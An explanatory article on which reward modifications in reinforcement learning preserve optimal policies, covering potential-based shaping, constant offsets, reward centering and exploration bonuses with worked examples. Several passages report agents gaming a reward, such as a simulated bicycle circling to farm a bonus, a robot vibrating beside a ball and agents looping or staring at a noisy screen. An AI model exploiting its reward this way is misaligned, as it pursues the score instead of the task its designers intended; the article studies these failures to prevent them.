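# Which reward modifications leave optimal policies unchanged and which create incentives

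## Rewards, optimal policies and what it means to leave them unchanged

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after every action, set by a rule that a human designer normally writes. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and large language models.

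Designers usually change the reward rule after first writing it. A robot arm that earns a point only for a finished assembly may never finish one by accident, so designers add smaller rewards for getting closer. Other additions make training less noisy or penalize the agent for breaking things. With any of these additions, a course of action that collects the added rewards may score higher than one that does the job. Proofs rule this out for some additions, but only under certain conditions, and an addition that is harmless in one setting can ruin behaviour in another.

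### A robot with a parcel

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s,a,s') for moving from state s to state s' by action a, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a trajectory (one run of states and actions) is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other has a higher expected return. Several policies can tie for the highest expected return, so the theory is stated in terms of a set of optimal policies.

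Suppose a delivery robot is in a hallway with a parcel, and γ is 0.9. The robot can wait, which gives no reward and leaves it where it is. It can hand the parcel in at the front desk, which gives a reward of 6 and ends the episode (a run with a definite end). Or it can walk to the recipient's office, which gives no reward. At the office, it can either wait or deliver the parcel for a reward of 10, which also ends the episode. Walking to the office and then delivering has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Using the front desk has a return of 6, and waiting forever has a return of 0.

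The value V(s) is the expected return from a state onwards. Under the optimal policy it is 10 in the office and 9 in the hallway. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a once and following the policy after that. In the hallway, Q is 9 for walking, 6 for the desk, and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for waiting, since a robot that waits one step can still deliver afterwards. Subtracting V from Q gives the advantage A(s,a), which is 0 for walking, −0.9 for waiting and −3 for the desk. So waiting once is a smaller mistake than choosing the desk, although always waiting is the worst of the three policies.

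### Three guarantees that are easy to confuse

A designer who calls a change to the reward safe may mean that it leaves the set of optimal policies the same, which is the usual meaning of "policy-invariant". Such a change can still alter how the other policies rank. Suppose the designer changes the reward at the front desk from 6 to −1. Delivering is still optimal, but waiting forever, which earns 0, is now better than going to the front desk.

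A stronger guarantee is that a modification preserves the whole ranking of policies by expected return. This matters because training often stops short of the optimum, and the ranking then determines which imperfect policies count as better. Only a narrow class of modifications preserves it. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) cites an earlier result by Skalse and Abate that two rewards rank all policies alike in a given environment exactly when they differ by some combination of three operations. The first multiplies the reward by a positive number. The second, potential-based shaping, adds the discounted change in a number attached to each state. The third redistributes reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

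Even when two rewards have the same optimal policies and the same rankings, a learning algorithm can do well on one and badly on the other. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, makes this point about the invariance theorems for shaping. They guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same, but they don't establish whether shaping helps or hurts learning in finite time.

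### Adding up the extra term

Because a return is a discounted sum of rewards, adding a term F(s,a,s') to the reward R gives a return equal to the return under R plus the return under F alone. If the expected return under F is the same for every policy, adding F changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves that adding a term F preserves the set of optimal policies for every original reward if and only if all policies earn the same expected return from F. The condition is necessary because, if the original reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, and they all remain optimal only if they earn the same amount from F. It is sufficient because, if every policy earns the same amount C from F, every expected return shifts by C and the ranking of policies stays the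 same. A term that preserves the optimal set for every original reward therefore also preserves the whole ranking. Jenner and colleagues also give the condition in a local form that is often easier to check: in every state the agent can reach, the best total obtainable from F must be equal for all available actions.

The test uses the expected total of the added reward, averaged over chance. Suppose the walk to the office ends at the east door or the west door with equal probability, and the designer adds 1 for east and subtracts 1 for west. Individual trajectories now have different totals, but no policy can change the odds of reaching either door, so the expected total is zero for every policy. The expected total can also vary with the starting state without changing which policies are optimal, because the agent does not choose where it starts.

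An addition creates an incentive when it fails the test, meaning that some policy earns more from the added term alone than another does. The gain may be too small to outweigh what the agent would lose on the original task, so an addition can fail the test and still leave the optimal policy unchanged in a particular case. Skalse and colleagues describe the full class of changes that preserve the optimal policies of one known task. The class is very wide, because a change only has to keep the same actions optimal in each state. But a designer has to know the optimal actions to use this class, and would then have little need to train an agent.

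### Multiplying the reward

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With a factor of three, the parcel robot's returns of 9, 6 and 0 become 27, 18 and 0. The factor has to be positive because a factor of zero makes all policies equal, and a factor of −1 makes waiting forever the best plan.

Tripling the reward amounts to adding F = 2R, whose totals of 18, 12 and 0 depend on the policy. This addition creates an incentive, but one exactly in line with the original reward. Adding the same F to a different task could easily change the best policy there. The trajectory-sum test is meant for terms that should leave the best policy unchanged whether or not they are in line with the task's reward.

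### Adding a constant

If the process never ends, adding a constant c to the reward at every step, whatever the state or action, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), which is 10c when γ is 0.9.

The parcel robot's choices affect when its episode ends. If it delivers, it takes two steps and collects c + 0.9c = 1.9c. If it chooses the desk, it takes one step and collects c. If it waits forever, it collects the full 10c.

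| Policy | Original return | +1 per step | +2 per step | −4 per step | +2 per step, even after the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk and deliver | 9 | 10.9 | 12.8 | 1.4 | 29 |
| Front desk | 6 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 26 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | 10 | 20 | −40 | 20 |

At c = +2, the robot does best to wait. At c = −4, it does best to leave the parcel at the front desk, because the penalty for a second step exceeds the extra reward from the better delivery. At c = +1, the better delivery is still optimal, but waiting now ranks above the front desk. Any positive c creates an incentive to wait, but waiting becomes optimal only once c exceeds about 1.11, when the extra 8.1c from waiting outweighs the 9 that the robot gives up by never delivering.

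The added constant changes the order of the policies because it stops when the episode ends. As the last column shows, if it continued after the end, every policy would collect 20 from it and the original order would return. The usual convention assigns zero reward after the end, which is neutral only if the rewards before the end have no bias.

This has caused failures in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examined a variant in which a classifier estimates how expert-like each action is, and the training program converts that estimate, D, into a reward. One common formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, while another, log D, is never positive. Although these rewards vary, their constant sign is enough to make the length of the episode matter.

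The example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. With the positive formula and a fully trained classifier, the reward is about 0.3 for the first move, about 0.477 for the last, and roughly zero for stepping back from the second state to the first. With γ at 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77. Going back once and repeating the first move before finishing gives 1.06, and every further loop adds more, so the agent gets a higher return by looping than by copying the expert.

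In a cruder experiment in the same paper, Kostrikov and colleagues isolated the effect of the offset by fixing the classifier's output at 0.5. The reward was then the same positive number at every step and contained no information about the expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to stay upright, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright prolongs the episode and the total reward depended only on the episode's length. When the task was to reach a block quickly with a robot arm, or to push one block next to another, the positive formula failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations. The paper's remedy was to have the program also learn a reward for the time after the episode ends, instead of assuming that reward is zero.

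Later experiments in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found that agents given positive rewards failed in every environment tested and ran each episode to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When there were other ways to end it, episodes were short and the success rate was lower. This kind of bias is easy to miss because the algorithm performs well on tasks that suit it. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, therefore includes a pair of tasks in which the agent can keep moving between two states or end the episode. All rewards are +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a fixed bias towards long or short episodes will pass one and fail the other.

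### A harmless constant can still spoil training

In a continuing task, one with no end, adding a constant to every reward passes the trajectory-sum test but can still make a large difference to learning. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained agents to manage a queue using Q-learning, a method that estimates action values from experience. Jobs of four priorities arrive at a set of servers, and the agent accepts or rejects each one, earning more for accepting the important ones. The researchers added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward to make five versions of the problem. All five rank policies identically, yet the learning curves differed substantially, even after the researchers subtracted the constants to compare them.

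The cause is the size of the values, since adding 8 to each reward adds 800 to every value when γ is 0.99. The agent has to learn that 800 separately for each action, and small errors in it can hide the differences between actions, which are all the agent needs to choose well. The same thing happens without a deliberate offset if the average reward is not zero. In a three-state example from the paper, with an average reward of 1, the state values are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92 when γ is 0.8, and 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99 when γ is 0.99. The gap between the best and worst states is about 2 in both cases, but the values are around 5 in the first case and around 100 in the second.

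Naik and colleagues address this by estimating the average reward during training and subtracting it. In theory, this centring leaves the problem unchanged, but with it Q-learning behaved much the same on all five versions of the queue. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested centring with several deep learning algorithms on simulated robot-control tasks and reports average improvements in reward per step of 8.5 to 158 per cent.

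In an episodic task, the same subtraction can erase the differences between good and bad policies, as Naik and colleagues warn. In their example, an agent moves through a grid and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. The average reward is −1, so centring makes every reward zero, and a policy that wanders forever becomes as good as the shortest path.

### Changing the reward or changing the estimate

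Policy-gradient algorithms adjust a policy directly, using sampled trajectories to estimate how to change the probability of each action. They commonly subtract a baseline from the return when computing this estimate, which makes it less noisy and leaves the reward unchanged. Bahrpeyma's survey puts such methods in a separate class from those that add a term to the reward, and applies the invariance theorems for shaping only to the additive class.

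Subtracting 5 from the parcel robot's reward at every step changes its best policy. The return for delivering falls from 9 to 9 − 9.5 = −0.5, while the return for the front desk falls only from 6 to 1, so the desk becomes the better choice. Subtracting a baseline of 5 from each return when estimating the gradient, with the reward unchanged, does not have this effect. The algorithm uses 4 for a delivery and 1 for the desk, but the expected returns it is optimizing are still 9 and 6. The gradient estimate also stays correct on average as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled action. The baseline may change how fast the agent learns, but it adds nothing to any policy's return.

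## The simulated bicycle that rode in circles and the shaping theorem

When the only reward lies at a distant goal, an agent may try actions almost at random for a long time before it reaches the goal. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. In its best-known failure, a simulated bicycle rode in circles.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded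 by the reinforcement function". On every lap, the agent earned a reward while riding towards the goal, then rode away from it without being penalized.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a soccer-playing robot received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Both agents could collect the bonus repeatedly without making progress on the task.

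### A goal two steps away

The same thing happens in an example small enough to work out by hand. An agent starts in a state called "far", from which it can step to "near". From "near" it can step to the goal, which gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode, or go back to "far". No other move gives a reward, and γ is 0.9. The return is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for going straight to the goal and 0 for going back and forth forever.

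Now a designer adds a reward of 1 for each step from "far" to "near" and nothing for the step back. Finishing is then worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. An agent that goes back and forth forever collects the bonus on every other step, for a total of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, so the best policy never finishes.

The designer can fix this by penalizing the step back, but the penalty has to be the right size. Potential-based shaping sets it by assigning a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. Let Φ be 1 in "near" and 0 elsewhere. Stepping from "far" to "near" then adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and stepping back adds 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The step back comes one move later, so its −1 is discounted to −0.9, and the round trip adds exactly 0.

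| | No addition | Bonus for approaching | Potential-based term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added for far → near | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Added for near → far | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Added for near → goal | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Return for finishing | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Return for endless back-and-forth | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |

Finishing keeps its original value of 3.6 because the agent gives back the 0.9 when it leaves "near" for the goal.

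The γ in the formula is easy to overlook. If the designer leaves it out and adds Φ(s') − Φ(s), the agent gains 1 on entering "near" and loses 1 on leaving, but the loss comes a step later and counts for only 0.9, so each round trip has a net gain of 0.1. With a potential of 10 in "near", the net gain is 1 per round trip, and the returns are again 4.6 for finishing and 5.26 for going back and forth.

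### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the cancellation holds for every MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor γ below 1. Let Φ assign any fixed number to each state, and let F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s). A policy is then optimal under the modified reward R + F exactly when it is optimal under the original reward R. Bahrpeyma credits the bicycle's failure with motivating the result.

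The γ in F must be the agent's discount factor, and in tasks that end, the potential of the final state must be 0. The theorem also covers tasks without discounting (γ = 1), under stricter conditions that Klassen sets out. There must be an end state that the agent can never leave and where it earns nothing more, and every policy must reach that state with probability 1. The far–near example would not qualify with γ = 1, because an agent there can avoid the goal forever.

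The theorem places no other demand on the potential, which can be low in good states and high in bad ones. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives "near" a potential of −5. Stepping into "near" now adds −4.5 to the reward, and stepping from there to the goal adds 5. The return from finishing is still −4.5 + 0.9 × (4 + 5) = 3.6.

To prove the theorem, add up F along a trajectory that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first three steps contribute

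(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)).

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second step adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. After three steps only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) is left, and after T steps this telescoping sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the episode has ended, Φ(s_T) is 0. If it never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards 0 as T grows, because γᵀ does and Φ is bounded when there are finitely many states. Either way, the shaping rewards total −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did.

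Every trajectory that starts in a state s therefore loses exactly Φ(s), including those that begin with a particular action a. Averaging over chance gives, for every policy,

V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s),

where V' and Q' are the values under the shaped reward. The subtracted number depends on the state and not on the action, so the action with the highest value stays the same, and the theorem follows. In the example, the best policy gives the two moves from "near" values of 4 (to the goal) and 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 (back to "far"). The potential of 1 lowers them to 3 and 2.24, and the gap between them is still 0.76.

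Since the equation holds for every policy, shaping also leaves near-optimal policies near-optimal, as Klassen notes. A policy whose return is 0.1 below the best under the shaped reward is also 0.1 below the best under the original one. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, add that the result also holds for agents that see only part of the state, because the cancellation happens along each trajectory regardless of what the agent observes.

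### Choosing a potential

A good choice of potential is the optimal value, Φ(s) = V(s). By the equation for V', the optimal value under the shaped reward is then 0 in every state. The best action in each state has an expected shaped reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent can choose the best action without looking ahead. In the far–near example, the potentials are 3.6 for far and 4 for near. Both steps towards the goal have a shaped reward of 0, and the step back has a shaped reward of 0.9 × 3.6 − 4 = −0.76.

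A designer rarely knows the optimal values, but a rough estimate may be good enough. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was the negative of the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for misdirected moves, and they also tested half that amount. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential estimated the remaining journey from the number of flags already collected.

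Experiments by Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that the form of an added reward matters even when the information in it is the same. They trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, to cross a small grid to a goal. A wall blocked the way in one task and a strip of lava in the other, each with one gap. Some agents received a bonus whenever a step reduced the straight-line distance to the goal, and no penalty when a step increased it. Others received a potential-based reward computed from the same distance.

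Going back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, because the agent has to turn round twice. With the one-sided bonus, repeating that loop forever is worth about 2, the same order of magnitude as reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task, and in testing they went in loops in almost every episode. With the potential-based version, agents reached the goal in 97 per cent of final test episodes in the wall task and 61 per cent in the lava task.

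The agents with no shaping did about as well or better, with success rates of 100 and 76 per cent. The potential had removed the incentive to loop, but it gave no useful guidance, since a straight line to the goal often runs into the obstacle. When the researchers measured distance along the shortest open path instead, success in the lava task rose to 93 per cent. These agents also learned faster than unshaped agents, though the difference was only just statistically significant. It was clearer when the researchers repeated the lava task with a narrower field of view.

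### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive number, any change to the reward "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". For every added term that does not come from a potential, there is some combination of dynamics (the probabilities that actions lead to particular states) and original reward for which the term makes the agent choose a worse policy. The converse does not imply that the term has this effect in every environment, or even in most.

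The bonus of 1 for stepping from "far" to "near" ruins the agent's behaviour when the goal is worth 4. It does no harm when the goal is worth 5, because finishing then has a return of 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, more than the 5.26 from going back and forth. The bonus is also harmless, whatever the goal is worth, if a door locks behind the agent and prevents it from stepping back.

A short construction shows why a bad case always exists. Imagine that the agent can end the episode directly from any state s, or go through another state s' and end it from there. Define Φ(s) as minus the added reward for ending directly from s. If the two routes always had the same added total, then

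F(s,s') + γF(s',end) = F(s,end),

which rearranges to F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s). So if F does not come from a potential, the two routes have different added totals for at least one pair of states. Now build an environment in which the agent has only these two routes from s, and choose the original reward so that the route with the smaller added total is better by half the difference. The added term reverses the agent's choice. (If F also depends on the action, two actions that lead to the same state may receive different amounts, and a similar construction works.)

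The far–near bonus can change the optimal policy even in an environment without loops. If "far" has a direct exit worth 0.5 and a detour through "near" worth nothing, the agent should take the exit, but a bonus of 1 makes the detour more attractive. It is therefore not enough to check that the agent can't collect a bonus repeatedly.

The converse applies when the designer knows nothing about the dynamics. Jenner and colleagues instead keep the dynamics fixed and vary only the original reward. Their condition is that every policy must earn the same expected total from the added term, and more additions meet it. One example is the parcel robot's bonus of 1 at the east door and penalty of 1 at the west door, which no potential produces.

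### Changes that are safe when the designer knows the dynamics

Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward changes are safe for a given purpose in a known environment. They use the term S'-redistribution, where S' is the next state, for changes of the east–west kind, which leave each action's average reward the same. Such a change can also assign any reward to transitions that never occur. They proved that two rewards give a policy the same action values, Q(s,a), exactly when they differ by an S'-redistribution. Potential-based shaping, by contrast, lowers all the action values in a state by the same amount.

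These two operations, alone or combined, are the only reward changes that preserve a Boltzmann-rational policy, which chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best. Its probabilities depend on the size of each action's advantage. Neither operation changes the advantages, but multiplying the reward by 3 would triple them and make the policy favour the best action more strongly. Multiplication is safe only if the designer cares about which policies are best, or how they rank, and not about the exact probabilities.

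The class of allowed reward changes is much larger if they only have to preserve the set of optimal policies. A new reward R₂ belongs to this class if the designer can assign a number Ψ(s) to each state s so that, for every action, the expected value of R₂ + γΨ(S') equals Ψ(s) if the action was optimal under the old reward and is less than Ψ(s) otherwise. Ψ(s) is then the optimal value of state s under the new reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that no other change preserves the set of optimal policies.

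In the far–near example, the designer could pick Ψ = 2 for "far" and Ψ = 7 for "near". The condition fixes the reward for stepping from "far" to "near" at 2 − 0.9 × 7 = −4.3 and the reward for reaching the goal at 7. The step back can have any reward below 7 − 0.9 × 2 = 5.2. If the designer sets it to 5, the agent is penalized 4.3 for approaching the goal and rewarded 5 for retreating. Finishing is still optimal, with a return of 2 against about 1.05 for going back and forth forever. The gap between the two actions in "near" has shrunk from 0.76 to 0.2, which potential-based shaping cannot do.

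| Change to the reward | What it preserves | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a positive number | The ranking of policies | Nothing about the task |
| Potential-based shaping | The ranking of policies and all advantages | The discount factor |
| Redistribution over next states | All action values | The transition probabilities |
| Any optimality-preserving change | Only the set of optimal policies | The discount factor, the transition probabilities and the optimal actions |

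Shaping can change how a reward ranks whole trajectories that begin in different states. It subtracts the potential of the starting state from each trajectory's return, so it can lower one return by more than another. Skalse and colleagues show that shaping preserves preferences between gambles over complete trajectories only if all possible starting states have the same potential. This does not affect an agent's choice of actions, because the starting state is already fixed when the agent acts.

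The last column of the table matters most when the environment changes. If the odds of reaching the east door rise from 50 to 60 per cent, the bonus of 1 and penalty of 1 average 0.2 instead of 0. A bonus and penalty of 1,000, which also average 0 at even odds, now average 200. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old, a redistribution that had no effect in the old environment can give an action any expected reward in the new one. This is a practical concern for robots, which engineers often train in a simulator that only approximates the real world. A potential-based term avoids this risk because the proof that it cancels doesn't use the transition probabilities.

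### A potential as a starting guess

Shaping can speed up learning even though it leaves the relative merits of all actions unchanged. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained how it does so for algorithms that keep a table of estimated action values. Q-learning, for example, starts with an initial estimate for each action in each state. After each move, it shifts the estimate for the action taken part of the way towards a target, which is the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state.

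Wiewiora compared two such learners, one that receives potential-based shaping rewards and one that receives only the original rewards but starts with the potential Φ(s) added to all its estimates in each state s. If both go through the same sequence of moves, their estimates change by the same amounts at every update.

The far–near example shows why. The shaped learner starts with all its estimates at 0, so the unshaped learner starts with estimates of 1 for both actions in "near" and 0 in "far". Both step from "far" to "near". The shaped learner receives 0.9 and its estimate for what follows is 0, so its target is 0.9. The unshaped learner receives nothing but its estimate for what follows is 1, so its target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If each moves its estimate halfway to the target, both estimates for that step become 0.45. Both learners then step back to "far". The shaped learner receives −1,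 so its target is −1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = −0.595, which is 0.595 below its current estimate of 0. The unshaped learner's target is 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, which is 0.595 below its current estimate of 1. Wiewiora proves by induction that the corrections match after any number of moves.

The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most common rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state, including the greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest estimate, and its usual variant, which occasionally tries a random action instead. Under any such rule, the two learners choose each action with the same probability, so they are equally likely to have any given experience. On this account, a potential in a table-based learner is a first guess at the value of each state, which experience then corrects.

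Wiewiora extended the result from Q-learning to related methods, but it does not cover a rule that depends on the absolute size of the estimates, or a potential that changes during training. It also assumes a separate table entry for each state. With continuous states, such as the position and speed of a robot arm, the agent has to approximate its values with a formula or a neural network, and there may be no way to set the initial estimates to match a chosen potential. Wiewiora suggested that shaping could still be useful there, particularly if the potential uses information that the agent's representation leaves out.

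The equivalence also means that a poor potential has the same drawbacks as poor initial estimates. Wiewiora points to earlier work on tasks where the agent must find a goal. If the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, high initial estimates keep this time polynomial because the agent favors untried actions.

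### Shifting the potential by a constant

Adding the same number to the potential of every non-final state does not change how those states rank by potential, and the theorem still applies. But learning speed can change greatly. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, traced this to the relation between the shaped reward and the agent's initial estimates.

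Suppose every estimate starts at the same number, Q₀. The first time the agent tries an action, the target is the shaped reward plus γQ₀, so the estimate rises if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls if it is smaller. A greedy agent repeats actions whose estimates have risen and avoids those whose estimates have fallen. So for the potential to guide early exploration, the shaped reward should be above (1 − γ)Q₀ for good moves and below it for bad ones.

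In the far–near example, with initial estimates of 0, the threshold is 0. The step forward adds 0.9 and the step back adds −1, so the guidance works. If the estimates start at 10, the threshold is 1, and even the step towards the goal lowers its estimate, from 10 towards a target of 0.9 + 9 = 9.9. To fix this, Müller and Kudenko add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-final state, which raises the shaped reward of every step except the last by b. Here b should be 1, which subtracts 10 from the potentials of "far" and "near". The step forward then adds 1.9, which is above the threshold, and the step back adds 0, which is below it.

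The exception for the last step distinguishes this shift from adding a constant to the reward. Giving the parcel robot 2 extra points per step made it wait forever. The equivalent shift in potential, −20 in every non-final state, also adds 2 to each ordinary step but adds 20 to the step that ends the episode. Delivering the parcel, using the front desk and waiting forever then all gain exactly 20, so the robot delivers.

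Müller and Kudenko tested the effect on a grid where the agent started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one, with initial estimates of −1, 0 or 1. The potential was an ideal guide to the goal. When the only reward was at the goal, agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the initial estimates. Otherwise, performance did not improve in that time, even though the potential ranked the states in the same order.

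The experimenters also used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table, on two standard control problems. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and receives −1 per step. Of the shifts tested, only b = 0 and b = 1 led to reliable solutions, and b = 1, which cancels the −1, gave the best ones. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and receives +1 per step, agents with b at or below 0 learned faster than unshaped agents, and those with b above 0 hardly learned.

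Shifting a potential does not fix every problem with it. When the potential is positive and varies smoothly, a small improvement can still bring a penalty, because discounting takes away more than the improvement adds. With γ at 0.9, a move that raises the potential from 9 to 9.5 has a shaping reward of 0.9 × 9.5 − 9 = −0.45. Müller and Kudenko reduced this effect by making the potential grow exponentially, so that the differences in potential between states are larger relative to the loss from discounting. Large shifts can also cause problems, because they put a large reward or penalty on the final step. In the version of the grid with −1 per step, some agents with the matching shift learned very quickly, while others kept returning to a place where the time limit had once cut an episode short.

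Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a shift, with less success. In their wall task with a narrow field of view, 3 of 10 agents trained with the shortest-path potential went in loops and never learned to reach the goal, while all 10 agents without shaping learned. The researchers suspected that the potential's sign was the cause. The potential was negative everywhere except at the goal, so an agent that stood still received a small positive reward at each step. This gives no advantage over a whole episode once rewards are discounted, but PPO updates the policy from short stretches of experience. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time had collected more undiscounted reward than episodes that reached the goal.

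To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential, which turned the small reward for standing still into a small cost. Two of 10 agents still failed to learn, and the average rate of looping across all 10 did not fall. With so few runs the comparison is rough, but the reward for standing still can't be the whole cause. They suggest two other possible causes, which they did not test. The first is that PPO relies on a second network to estimate values, and under shaping that network has to learn V(s) − Φ(s). The potential Φ depends on the whole map, which an agent with a narrow view can't see. The second is that the training software automatically rescales rewards, and the shaping terms affect that rescaling.

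## Exploration bonuses rewritten as potentials

The designers of the potentials in the last section knew roughly where the goal was. When designers don't know this, they often reward the agent for novelty instead. A curiosity bonus, also called intrinsic motivation, is an added reward for reaching states that the agent has seldom visited or where a prediction program still makes large errors.

A curiosity bonus fails the trajectory-sum test because the agent's choices determine how much of the bonus it collects. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* recounts a well-known experiment in which researchers put a screen flashing random images into a simulated maze. The agent stayed to watch the screen because random images never become predictable. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves a similar result for an environment in which the agent can either make an informative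 inspection or keep a display of changing labels running. The bonus for an observation is 1/√(N + 1), where N is roughly the number of times the agent has seen it before. When the bonus is summed over 64 or more steps, every policy that maximizes the total skips the inspection. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that two newer bonuses, E3B and NovelD, are not potential-based and so may change the optimal policy.

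Rewriting an exploration bonus as a potential would remove the incentive it creates. But novelty wears off during training and depends on the agent's history as well as its current state, so an ordinary potential, which is a fixed function of the current state, can't represent it. The potential's value at the end of an episode also needs care, even when the potential is fixed.

### Two exits

Suppose an agent can leave a room by two exits, γ is 1 and the room has a potential of 0. Exit A gives no reward and has a potential of 2, while exit B gives a reward of 1 and has a potential of 0. The agent should take exit B because its reward is higher. With shaping, exit A has a return of 0 + 2 = 2 and exit B has a return of 1 + 0 = 1, so the agent takes exit A.

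The telescoping sum from the last section, γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) after N steps, shows why. The agent can't change the second term, but it can often change the first by choosing the state s_N in which the episode ends. Grześ pointed this out in 2017 and proposed setting the potential to 0 at the last step of every episode. Exit A then has a return of 0 and exit B still has a return of 1.

Giving all exits the same non-zero potential is enough when γ is 1, but not when the agent discounts. With γ at 0.9 and a potential of 2 at every exit, leaving after one step adds 1.8 and leaving after five steps adds only about 1.18, so the agent gains more by leaving sooner. Grześ's rule also covers episodes that stop at a time limit, so the same state has its usual potential in the middle of an episode and a potential of 0 if time runs out there. Bahrpeyma warns that when a program learns the potential from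 data, the designer has to impose this condition explicitly, because training does not guarantee it.

### Potentials that change during learning

In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended the shaping theorem to potentials that change while the agent learns. Write Φ_k for the version in force at step k. The added reward for moving from s to s' at that step is

γΦ_{k+1}(s') − Φ_k(s).

The state the agent leaves is valued with the version of the potential in use when the agent leaves it, and the state it enters with the version in use when it arrives. Each step therefore subtracts the same potential that the previous step added, so the terms cancel as they do for a fixed potential. Only −Φ₀(s₀) remains, provided that the potentials stay bounded and the final one is 0.

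The far–near example from the last section shows what goes wrong if the versions of the potential do not match. In this case, the novelty potential of "near" drops from 1 to 0.5 as the agent arrives, the potential of "far" stays at 0, and γ is 0.9. With the correct versions, arriving adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and leaving one step later subtracts 0.5, which discounts to 0.45, so the two cancel. If the program uses the old version on arrival, arriving adds 0.9 and leaving still subtracts 0.45 after discounting, for a net gain of 0.45. A novelty potential falls with every visit, so this mistake always favours visiting and restores part of the curiosity bonus.

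This mistake is easy to make with a replay buffer, a store of past moves from which many algorithms learn repeatedly. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If the program recomputes only the arrival term with a newer potential, the potentials no longer cancel. If it recomputes both terms with the current potential, this is ordinary fixed shaping, which is safe, although the agent faces a new shaped problem after every update.

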